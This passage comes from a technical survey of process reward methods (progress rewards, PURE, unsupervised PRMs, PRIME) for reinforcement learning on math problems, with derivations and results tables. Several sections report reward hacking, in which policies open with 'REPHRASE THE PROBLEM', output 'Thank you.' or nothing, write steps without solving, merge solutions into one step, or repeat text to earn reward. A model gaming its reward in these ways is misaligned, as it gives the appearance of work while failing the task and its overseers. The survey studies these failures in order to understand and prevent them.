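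Four attempts make the difference between the steps almost three times as large, and 256 attempts eliminate it. The best *K* depends on the problem. Best-of-4 halves small differences between steps when the policy succeeds about half the time, and removes nearly all of them when it succeeds 90% of the time. Best-of-4 therefore shifts the training signal toward problems the policy rarely solves, which a higher learning rate would not do. When Setlur and colleagues used the effective reward to guide beam search with Google's open Gemma 2B model, best-of-4 worked better than 2, 8, 16 or 32 attempts.

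They also offer a theorem about which provers help. For a small update of size ε, with α = 1, they bound the policy's improvement from below by

$$C\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(A^{\mu})+A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big]$$

where *C* is a positive constant. The variance measures how strongly the prover distinguishes between the policy's possible next steps, and the product measures how far the prover and the policy agree about them. On this account, even a prover weaker than the policy can help if it separates the steps well.

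The published proof seems to lose a minus sign, however, and the variance term is hard to believe. A policy that almost never finishes a solution correctly, whatever step it has just taken, can't improve much in one small update, however well the prover distinguishes its steps. Calculating the immediate improvement directly gives approximately

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[(A^{\pi})^2+A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big]$$

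so what matters at first is whether the prover agrees with the policy's own prospects. In the example, if the policy takes the good step a quarter of the time, adding the best-of-4 prover raises the improvement from 0.0012ε to 0.0045ε. For a policy that never succeeds, *A*<sup>π</sup> is zero everywhere, and any benefit from the prover has to build up over many updates.

### Why the progress rewards must not be added up

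If each step's return included all later progress rewards, almost all of the prover's contribution would cancel out. Suppose the prover starts with a 40% chance of success, and the policy writes four steps that end in the right answer.

| Step | Prover's chance after the step | Own progress | Sum of own and later progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
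| 3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

The second step halved the prover's chance, yet its sum is positive. Each sum telescopes, as Delta's does, and only the first and last chances remain:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{K}A^{\mu}(s_j,a_j)=r_{\text{answer}}-V^{\mu}(s_k)$$

After the last step the solution is complete, so the prover's chance of success is the answer reward. The other term, *V*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*<sub>k</sub>), is the prover's chance of success before step *k*. It doesn't depend on which step the policy takes there, so it acts as a baseline. It can make the updates less noisy, but the expected gradient (the average update) has the same direction as with the answer reward alone and differs only in size.

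In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) build on the same result for averages. A policy's expected total progress equals its success rate minus the prover's, which is constant. The policy with the most expected total progress therefore has the highest success rate, whichever prover is used. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that if the reward is the prover's chance of success instead of its progress, the policy with the most reward may not have the highest success rate.

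Their main theorem weakens the case for step rewards in general. If a fixed dataset covers the relevant steps well enough, learning from total rewards alone requires more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. They suggest that any practical advantage of step rewards comes from limitations of the training algorithms. But a polynomial factor can be large when a solution has hundreds of steps, so a practical advantage would not contradict the theorem.

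The cancellation is an instance of potential-based shaping, the technique whose subtraction Delta reverses. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, as *TACO* (2026) restates it, that adding

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to a reward does not change which policies are best. Here *s* and *s*′ are the partial solutions before and after a step, Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1 and the prover's chance of success as the potential, *F* is exactly the step's progress.

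*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that for tasks that end after a finite number of steps, the potential must be zero at the end. Progress rewards break this condition because the prover's chance of success at the end of a correct solution is 1. This is harmless here because the progress rewards, weighted by α, and the answer reward add up to (1 + α)*r*<sub>answer</sub> − α*V*<sup>μ</sup>(*s*<sub>1</sub>), which only gives the answer more weight.

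*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses shaping with step bonuses that are differences between a reward model's scores. Under GRPO, the intermediate scores cancel and leave only the score of the finished response, so the program saves computation by not scoring the steps in between. *SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount depend on length, to discourage long reasoning that makes little progress. With a discount of γ = 0.98, for example, a step that leaves the chance of success at 0.5 earns 0.49 − 0.50 = −0.01.

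Setlur and colleagues avoid the cancellation by crediting each step only with its own progress. Their training objective treats partial solutions from the previous version of the policy as fixed, so the prover's reward affects only the choice of the next step. Training would use the third column of the table above, so the second step would get −0.3 from the prover, but the *Q*<sup>π</sup> term would still reward it for leading to the right answer.

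This gives up the guarantee that shaping provides. With α = 5, a step that raises the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer by 0.1 but lowers the policy's by 0.3 gains 0.2 overall, so training can favor steps that help the prover but hurt the policy. The prover must differ enough from the policy to add information but be similar enough that such conflicts are rare.

### The policy that rephrased the question

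Setlur and colleagues also tried replacing the prover's progress with its chance of success, making the reward *Q*<sup>π</sup> + α*Q*<sup>μ</sup>. Over several training runs, the policy learned to begin every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover can solve most problems from there, so the line earned nearly the full prover reward. Under the progress reward it would have earned about zero, because the prover could solve the problem just as well without it.

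They write that these policies only rephrase the question and fail to solve it. This slightly overstates the failure, because in their four printed examples the policy then names a method and jumps to an answer with little working, and one of those answers, 5*n* + 10 for the sum of five consecutive integers starting at *n*, is correct. The failure otherwise resembles the empty opening steps, such as "Find known numbers", that Gao and colleagues saw with raw PRM scores.

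In theory, the two rewards should lead to the same policy. They differ by *V*<sup>μ</sup>, which is the same for every possible next step and should cancel out if training compared them all. In practice, training samples only a few. If most of those steps rephrase the question and earn a large positive reward, rephrasing becomes more likely before the policy has tried enough alternatives. Training did subtract a learned baseline, but the baseline was presumably too inaccurate to remove the prover's contribution.

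### Results on Gemma 2B and 9B

Setlur and colleagues started with Gemma 2B and 9B models that had already learned to imitate correct solutions, then trained them on MATH with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. They set the weight α to 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, and most values from 0.5 to 6 worked better than training without the prover.

PAV training raised accuracy by 11 points for the 2B model and 15 points for the 9B model. Setlur and colleagues report that both models scored more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards, and that the 2B model reached the same accuracy as outcome training in about a sixth of the iterations. In an appendix to the conference version, they give slightly lower figures for the 9B model: a 6-point lead and five times the sample efficiency.

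These efficiency figures leave out the compute used to build the PAV. For each policy, the researchers collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and sampled 20 continuations from each, for a total of about 6 million. The 2B training run had 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32, which is about 320,000 rollouts if the batch size counts rollouts. Continuations are shorter than full solutions, and developers can reuse a trained PAV, but for a single run, generating the labels probably took far more compute than the PAV saved in rollouts.

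The baseline is also unclear. Setlur and colleagues call it training with an ORM, but their formula for it uses an exact match with the known answer. If the baseline used a learned ORM, the 7-point lead doesn't show that progress rewards add anything to an exact answer check, which is the comparison that matters for most mathematical training.

The PAV-trained 2B policy also found a wider range of solutions. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in *N* attempts was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards, for every *N* up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the model that had only imitated solutions. This is probably because an outcome reward discourages every step of a failed rollout, while a progress reward can still encourage the good ones, so the policy keeps using more approaches.

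Setlur and colleagues tried the original 2B and 9B models as provers. The 2B prover worked better for both policies, although the policies overtook both provers within a few updates. They suggest that the 9B prover could finish the solution from so many positions that it could not distinguish between steps. In beam search, however, the 9B prover was the best choice for the 2B policy. The theory explains why very weak and very strong provers fail, but developers still have to find a good one by trial and error, and Setlur and colleagues regard choosing provers for a changing policy as an open problem.

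### Tests against the answer reward

Qu, Yang, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, compared a progress bonus with a 0/1 answer reward. They split long solutions into episodes at words such as "Wait". The prover was the same model, told that its time was up and it had to answer immediately. This differs from using the policy as its own prover, because a model that must answer now has a different chance of success from one that can keep reasoning.

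During training, the policy writes part of a solution and stops after a random number of episodes. The program then samples several endings. In half of them the policy must answer at once, and in the other half it can continue reasoning. Comparing the two groups shows whether further reasoning helps, so no PAV is needed. The table gives average accuracy over five math benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward (GRPO) | Answer reward and progress bonus |
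| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

The improvement is two to three times that of the answer reward, as Qu and colleagues report, but the answer reward improved these models so little that the difference is only about one point. For the first model, much of that difference comes from a 2.7-point lead on AIME 2024, which is less than one problem in 30. The gain in efficiency is larger, since the policy needed about a third fewer tokens than the GRPO-trained one to reach the same performance. By contrast, an explicit length penalty lowered the first model's average to 50.8.

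A different kind of process reward had a larger effect in *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark paper on whether reasoning and answers agree. Adding a judge's verdict on the reasoning to an answer-only reward raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score from 37.1% to 41.7% and Qwen3-14B-Base's from 43.2% to 47.1%. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also checked the answers in both conditions. Because this reward measures whether the reasoning is valid, the result supports checking steps more than rewarding progress.

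Progress rewards should be most useful when the policy never reaches the right answer, because the answer reward then provides no signal. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a puzzle in which the model must find a path through a star-shaped graph. Plain answer rewards and progress rewards both succeeded on a small graph that the model already solved about 20% of the time, but both failed completely on a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each.

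At first the prover never succeeded either, so every progress reward was zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then built provers from models that solved the large graph about 65% and 85% of the time. These gave nonzero rewards for at least half the steps, but the policy still learned nothing useful and often filled its output with repeated characters or words. They suspect the provers were too unlike the policy, which fits the point that a prover helps immediately only where its rewards agree with the policy's own chances of success.

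They wrote their own implementation because no official code was available, and a graph puzzle may differ from mathematics in important ways. They made the task learnable without step rewards by mixing in an equal number of smaller graphs with five branches of five nodes. The policy could sometimes solve those, and after training on the mixture with answer rewards alone, it learned to solve the large ones too. Adding easier graphs with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, did not help.

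## PURE: scoring a solution by its weakest step

PURE (process supervised reinforcement learning), a method from Cheng and colleagues, keeps an ordinary PRM and changes only how training combines its step scores. Unlike progress rewards, it doesn't need a second model that can finish the policy's solutions. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each one by its lowest step score, since one false step can ruin a solution. Training, however, usually credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues blame this mismatch for most of the reward hacking seen with PRMs, so PURE uses the lowest score in training too.

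Another common way to rank solutions is to multiply the step scores. In a blog post about PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for not doing this. Their PRM gives faulty steps negative scores, so two bad steps of −0.5 would multiply to +0.25. The scores of long solutions would also shrink toward zero, since even fifty good steps of 0.95 multiply to about 0.08.

### How the lowest score becomes a return for each step

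Let *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>n</sub> be the PRM's scores for a solution, and *w* the position of the lowest. PURE gives step *t* the return

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one therefore gets the worst step's score, and every later step gets zero. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led the policy to its worst step, and the later ones cannot change the minimum score.

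Training programs already add up rewards, so Cheng and colleagues produce this return by changing the rewards and leaving the rest of the code alone. They multiply each score by a weight:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The minus signs give the lowest score the largest weight. Lowering the temperature *T* concentrates more weight on that score, and as *T* approaches zero, the worst step gets all of it. PURE uses *T* = 0.1, which closely approximates this limit. *G*<sub>t</sub> is the sum of the weighted scores from step *t* onward.

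Suppose the PRM gives four steps the scores 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and −0.4. The exponential for the third step is *e*<sup>7</sup>, about 1,097, and for the fourth it is *e*<sup>4</sup>, about 55. Those for the first two are below 0.001. The third step's weight is therefore 1,097/1,151, or 0.953.

| Step | PRM score | Weight | Weighted score | Return, PURE | Return, summed scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
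| 1 | 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.686 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.686 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0.953 | −0.667 | −0.686 | −1.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.047 | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.4 |

Summing the step scores encourages the opening step of a failed solution, and a policy that wrote only such openings would get an even higher return. PURE discourages the first three steps equally. Its return also stays within the range of a single step's score, regardless of the number of steps.

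But PURE assigns credit coarsely. The two correct steps get the same return as the mistake, whereas applying Clip and then Delta would penalise the faulty steps themselves. In this respect PURE resembles the answer reward, which makes every step of a wrong solution less likely. Cheng and colleagues consider this similarity an advantage.

The PURE paper illustrates the method with a nine-step solution from a real training run, in which the fifth step is the first mistake. PURE's returns fall from −0.14 at the first step to −0.32 at the fifth, so the mistake gets the heaviest penalty. But these figures assume *T* = 1. At the temperature used in the main training runs, the same PRM scores give each of the first five steps a return of −0.66, so the method no longer distinguishes the mistake from the four good steps before it.

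Li and colleagues raise the related objection that taking the minimum can give too much weight to a mistake that the policy later corrects. PURE penalises everything up to the mistake and gives the correction almost no reward. This could matter a lot for models like R1-Zero, which often revise their earlier claims.

### The incentive to write less

PURE removes most of the incentive to pad a solution, because adding filler steps cannot raise the minimum step score. The softmax version leaves a little of this incentive. For example, a solution with two steps that score 0.9 and 0.8 has a total weighted score of 0.83, and adding 100 filler steps that score 0.98 raises it to 0.97. Filler can't raise a bad solution's score in the same way, because a step that scores −0.7 keeps nearly all the weight.

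The stronger incentive is now to write fewer steps. Each added step could receive a low score, and none can raise the minimum. If the PRM gave a random 5% of steps a low score, a ten-step solution would have a 60% chance of avoiding one, and a one-step solution would have a 95% chance. The PRM's part of the reward doesn't require the policy to reach an answer.

### Results on three Qwen models

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the human step labels in PRM800K. It did well on the usual tests. When it chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it got 62.6% right, versus 57.4% for a majority vote. It also had the best average score to date on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution.

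They then trained three policies on about 8,000 problems from the three hardest levels of MATH, using RLOO with eight rollouts per problem. One set of runs used only the PRM, another used only an answer reward of 1 or 0, and a third used the PRM on every problem and the answer reward on only 800 of them. No run used a format reward.

Training collapsed by step 25 with summed scores but remained stable for more than 200 steps with the minimum score. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

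| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Answers only | PRM and a tenth of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

So PRM scores alone did about as well as known answers. On MATH-500, the runs with a PRM also needed about 30% of the training steps to match the answer-only run. One likely reason is that the answer reward gives no signal when all eight rollouts are right or all are wrong, while the PRM can still score them differently. The saving in total work must be smaller, because the PRM has to score every rollout and people first had to label 800,000 steps.

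The combined reward did best on all three models. Cheng and colleagues emphasise the 53.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five points above the answer reward alone. The next table shows the combined reward's lead over the answer reward on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | +4.8 | +3.2 | +1.8 |
| Minerva Math | +5.2 | +0.3 | +3.7 |
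| OlympiadBench | +4.0 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | −3.3 | +6.7 |
| AMC23 | +5.0 | +22.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | +3.8 | +5.0 | +2.7 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nine tenths of the lead comes from AMC23, a contest set of 40 problems. Its 22.5-point lead there amounts to nine problems, and without AMC23 its average lead would be 0.6 points. The other two models' leads are smaller but are better evidence for the combined reward, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, which gained four to five points on each of the three larger benchmarks. Half of the smallest model's lead comes from two AIME problems.

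Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from each run, which favours lucky scores on small tests. Their published training records, *Logs of PURE*, suggest that the paper's 82.5% on AMC23 was partly luck. The records include three more runs with the combined reward, using different numbers of problems and known answers, which scored 65.0%, 67.5% and 72.5% on AMC23. These runs averaged 48.3%, 49.4% and 50.9% over the five benchmarks, compared with 53.3% for the run in the paper. Cheng and colleagues conclude that more data or more answers don't always help, but luck is a simpler explanation. Replacing the 82.5% with the mean of the other three scores lowers the paper's average to 50.4%.

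The logs also show that training on summed PRM scores was stable when all 8,000 problems had answer rewards. It reached an average of 51.2%, about the same as the 50.9% for the minimum with the same answer rewards. The minimum therefore seems to matter most when known answers are scarce. Gao and colleagues, however, found that summed scores ruined training even though every problem had an answer reward. This may be because their PRM never gave a negative score, so even a worthless step added to the total.

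All three policies are Qwen2.5 models, which can improve even with random rewards, so their gains after training are weak evidence that the PRM helped. The comparison with the answer reward is fairer because both runs started from the same model. A run on a Llama model would still have been a useful check, since *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) notes that Llama models do not improve with random rewards.

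### Three hacks

Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In PRM-only training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM's reward rose at about step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only run and call it inevitable. The 49.3% in the table comes from a checkpoint saved before the policy collapsed. A developer with no known answers to check against would need another sign, such as a sudden drop in solution length, to know when to stop training.

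The paper describes three kinds of reward hacking. One is thinking without solving, which summing the step scores encouraged. Asked to add the reciprocals of cos² 10°, sin² 20° and sin² 40°, a policy wrote seven steps with headings about trigonometric identities. Each step was reasonable, but the policy carried out none of them. The last step was to add the results and obtain the final value, yet the policy never gave the answer, which is 12.

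Another hack was to write the whole solution as one step. The training program starts a new step at each blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. The cause was an unsuitable baseline, which subtracted the other rollouts' average weighted score per step once for every step in the solution. Suppose that average is 0.2 and two solutions each have a total weighted score of 0.8. The first step of a four-step solution then has an advantage of 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, while the only step of a one-step solution has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

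In the paper's example, the problem asks for the median to the base of an isosceles triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The policy placed the triangle on a grid as though the two equal sides met at a right angle, and got √545, about 23.3, instead of the correct length of 30. Because the whole solution was in one step, the PRM could no longer distinguish the correct beginning from the mistake. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum solution length instead of the number of steps.

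The most common hack in PRM-only training was to leave out the solution. The policy output "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing, and the PRM scored these replies highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from only the question and the text so far. A harmless remark therefore gets the same score whether it begins a solution or is the whole reply. They suggest that a PRM that generates a written assessment might do better, but they did not test one.

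Their practical remedy was to add known answers for a tenth of the problems. The run with these answers stayed stable for 500 steps. This is somewhat surprising, because the average reward the policy is trying to increase is then

$$\text{average lowest score}+0.1\times\text{accuracy on the problems with known answers}$$

A policy that gives up on every problem loses at most 0.1 in average answer reward. If empty replies raise the average lowest step score by more than that, the hack still increases total reward. In that case, the known answers may have kept the policy from finding the hack, but they did not remove the incentive to use it. If every problem had an answer reward, the average loss could be as high as 1.

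### Correct answers in repetitive solutions

Training can also collapse when the reward includes a check against known answers. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the weight of the PRM scores doubled in the combined reward. For 360 steps, training continued normally, and the model's wrong solutions were longer and more repetitive than its right ones. At step 361, the answer checker began to mark as correct some solutions that were highly repetitive or ran into the length limit. By step 365, both reward and accuracy had collapsed. The whole change took five updates, each made from 512 rollouts.

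Cheng and colleagues call these solutions pseudo-positives. The answer checker tests only the final answer, so it rewards a repetitive solution as much as a clean one. The PRM could in principle have given these solutions low scores, but its training data contained no such text. A repeated true statement is still true, so a PRM that scores only correctness would not penalize the repetition.

Giving pseudo-positives an answer reward of 0 instead of 1 made little difference. The detector looked for identical runs of text, and the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

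The timing supports their view that rewarded repetition caused the collapse but doesn't prove it. Repetition could also have been an early symptom of a policy that was already failing for another reason, and the remedy's failure is consistent with both explanations. A better test would have been to restart from step 360 and remove every repetitive solution by hand.

### Training on PRM scores alone with AIME problems

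The policies in PURE could solve many of their training problems from the start. In the two AIME runs described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues instead tested PRM-only training on problems the policy could almost never solve. Both runs used GRPO and the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but with different publicly available PRMs.

One run used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and, much as PURE does, took the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. As mentioned earlier, the policy reduced its output to one harmless sentence and earned a perfect reward with zero accuracy. A separate test of the same PRM may help explain why. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question from ordinary solutions, the PRM's scores fell by only 0.07 on average. If the PRM makes so little use of the question, it is unlikely to penalise a reply that doesn't address it.

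The other run used the score that Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B gave the last step. That PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so in theory it should not have rewarded empty text. The policy instead learned to write elaborate solutions that scored above 0.8 but were right less than 4% of the time.

To measure how much of this reward came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the trained policy's rephrased solutions. The share of the gain that disappeared is

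$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=0.43$$

Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, so a drop of 0.169 is unusually large. It suggests that the policy had learned to use particular phrases that the PRM overrated. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% of the gain to content. But the higher-scoring content did not come with more correct answers, so much of that 57% was probably reward hacking too.

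The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the PRMs. A policy that succeeds in 3% of its attempts gets no right answer in 78% of groups of eight, so it might have learned little from an answer reward either. Tiwari and colleagues report no control run with an answer reward, so it is unclear how much the policy could have improved. Still, the runs show that a PRM's score can approach its maximum while the policy solves almost nothing.

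### A PRM trained without labels

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested whether hacking depends on the labels used to train the PRM. They trained one PRM on PRM800K solutions with human labels and another on the same solutions without labels or known answers. Both started from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

The unsupervised PRM learns from what this model already considers plausible. A program shows the model a solution, with a plus sign after each correct step and a minus sign after the first faulty one, and reads off the probability the model gives to each sign. For a proposed first mistake at step *j*, the score is

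$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to a plus sign after each. The probability that the first mistake is in step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50. The probability that there is no mistake is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.22. Steps 1 and 2 are less likely places for the first mistake, so step 3 is the best guess.

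Judging solutions one at a time is not very accurate. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore place about 13 solutions in one prompt, so the earlier solutions and their marks serve as examples for the later ones. They train the PRM by reinforcement learning to propose positions that score well together. The model tends to favour giving every solution the same verdict, such as "no mistakes", so they subtract a penalty when too many verdicts are of this kind.

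The two PRMs were equally good at selecting solutions. When each chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the human-label PRM averaged 60.0% over three benchmarks and the unsupervised one 60.1%. They behaved very differently as training rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's own code and ran each combination three times. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, and a dagger marks results from the last checkpoint before hacking began in at least one run.

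| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| Human-label PRM | Collapsed too early to test | Collapsed too early to test | 45.8† |
| Human-label PRM and a tenth of the answers | 47.2† | Collapsed too early to test | 46.5† |
| Unsupervised PRM | 48.6† | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| Unsupervised PRM and a tenth of the answers | 48.2† | 54.1 | 47.2 |

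The human-label PRM led to hacking on all three policies, even with answers known for a tenth of the problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it happened within 50 updates. The policies ended up writing almost nothing, and the PRM gave such replies a reward of about 0.65. The arithmetic above would predict this, since an answer reward on a tenth of the problems is worth at most 0.1 on average. So Cheng and colleagues' remedy did not work with another PRM, even one trained on the same human labels. In one comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, hacking began earlier with the answers than without them.

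With the unsupervised PRM, both Math models completed all 532 updates without any sign of hacking. This is strong evidence that PRM-only training does not always end in hacking, at least within runs of this length. It also casts doubt on the explanation that the PRM's left-to-right reading makes empty replies inevitable, because the unsupervised PRM also reads left to right.

Scoring a solution by its weakest step did not stop reward hacking on Qwen2.5-7B. After about 100 updates, the model learned to write one correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, it wrote that 2*n* − 7 must be 3 or −3, then stopped. The PRM scored this step 0.99. The step is correct and relevant, so the reward is more at fault than the PRM, because it takes the lowest score and doesn't require an answer.

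Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third PRM with the same ordinary supervised learning they had used for the human-label PRM, but on labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. Policies trained on its scores no longer learned to write empty replies. Qwen2.5-7B instead learned to put a complete solution into a single long step, and the example in the paper reaches the right answer. They conclude that the type of hacking depends mainly on the labels, not on how the PRM learned from them. They don't know which property of the labels is responsible.

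The unsupervised PRM's lead over the answer reward is less certain than its stability. Its largest lead is four points, on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But Cheng and colleagues' answer-only run of that model averaged 46.0% on the same three benchmarks, while the answer-only run here averaged 43.2%, so much of the lead may come from a weak baseline. Cheng and colleagues reported their best checkpoint and allowed longer solutions, which could explain some of the difference. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two answer-only results are within 0.1 points of each other, and the unsupervised PRM leads by 1.7 points.

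*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM with labels from final answers, using a softmax-weighted sum like PURE's to attribute a solution's outcome to its weakest step. This PRM does worse than those trained on human step labels, and the paper leaves its use in reinforcement learning as an open problem because of reward hacking.

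## PRIME: step rewards learned from answers alone

The PRM in PURE stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy could learn to produce text that the PRM overrated. Retraining a PRM on the policy's latest solutions should help, but it normally requires new step labels for every batch. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids step labels. Its method, PRIME (unrelated to the benchmark of that name), trains a reward model only to tell right solutions from wrong ones, derives a reward for every token from that model, and retrains the model on each new batch of rollouts. In principle, this meets DeepSeek's objections to PRMs, because nobody has to define or judge steps and the retraining takes few extra resources.

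### How one score splits into token rewards

PRIME builds on Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. Many ORMs are language models with an extra layer that outputs a score. Theirs remains an ordinary language model, and its score for a solution depends on how much more probable it finds the text than a reference model does:

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

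Here π<sub>φ</sub> is the reward model, *T* is the number of tokens, and β sets the scale (0.05 in both papers). A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Each term in the sum is one token's reward.

Training the reward model requires only a label for each answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A sigmoid function converts the total score into a predicted chance that the answer is right, and each update moves the prediction toward the label. These updates make right solutions more probable under the reward model and wrong ones less probable.

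Suppose the policy answers "What is 6 × 9?" with three tokens, the last of which is the wrong number, 56.

| Token | Reference probability | Reward model's probability | Ratio | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | +0.009 |
| : | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.10 | +0.005 |
| 56 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.069 |
| Whole solution | 0.160 | 0.053 | 0.33 | −0.055 |

"56" gets nearly all the blame, although no label marked that token specifically. Each update pushes every token of a solution in the same direction, up or down. "Answer" appears in both right and wrong solutions, so the pushes on it largely cancel out. The pushes on "56" after this question are all downward.

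Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of the rewards up to token *t* is a kind of average over the ways the reference model might finish the solution:

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

This value lies between the mean final score, corresponding to *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels, and the highest final score, corresponding to its hard labels. With β = 0.05, it is close to the highest. If correct solutions score 1 and incorrect ones 0, a partial solution that the reference model completes correctly half the time has a value of 0.97, and one that it completes correctly once in a hundred attempts still has a value of 0.77.

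The proof uses only the fact that next-token probabilities add up to 1, so the result holds for any two language models, even if the reward model has learned nothing. The result guarantees that the token rewards agree with the reward model's own scores for finished solutions, but those scores can still be wrong.

Such models were good at selecting correct solutions for the compute they required. Yuan and colleagues trained several versions on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, then had them choose among up to 64 solutions to MATH-500 problems from three different language models. The best version averaged 50.4% accuracy, and the version PRIME later adopted averaged 48.4%. A reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* averaged 47.8% and took about 39 times as much compute as PRIME's version. Training their models further on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels did not help. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,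 with no reward training, reached 45.8% when it scored steps by its own probabilities. A single solution was right 39.1% of the time on average, so over half of the best version's gain came from preferring text to which a good language model already assigns high probability.

### One round of training

Cui and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate 230,000 worked solutions. They then used copies of the resulting model as the policy, the reward model and the fixed reference. The reward model and the reference were identical at first, so every token reward started at zero.

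In each round the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. The *PRIME* code repository describes a filter that keeps only problems the policy got right between 20% and 80% of the time. With four solutions per problem, this removes only the groups where the answers are all right or all wrong. PRIME therefore doesn't learn from groups where every answer is wrong, which is a potential benefit of step rewards.

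The reward model scores each token in the remaining solutions and then trains on those solutions with their answer labels. The program computes the returns from token rewards and answer rewards separately and adds them. Without discounting, the advantage of token *t* is

$$A_t=\sum_{s=t}^{T}\big(r_\phi(y_s)-b\big)+\big(r_{\text{answer}}-\bar r_{\text{others}}\big)$$

where *b* is the average token reward in the other solutions to the same problem, and the last term is their average answer reward.

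If two of the four solutions in the example were right, the answer part for the wrong one is 0 − 2/3, or −0.667. With *b* = −0.01, the advantages of its three tokens are −0.692, −0.711 and −0.726. The policy becomes less likely to write any of the three tokens, as it would under the answer reward alone, but the mistake gets the largest correction. The update uses PPO's limit and no KL penalty.

### Gains over the answer reward

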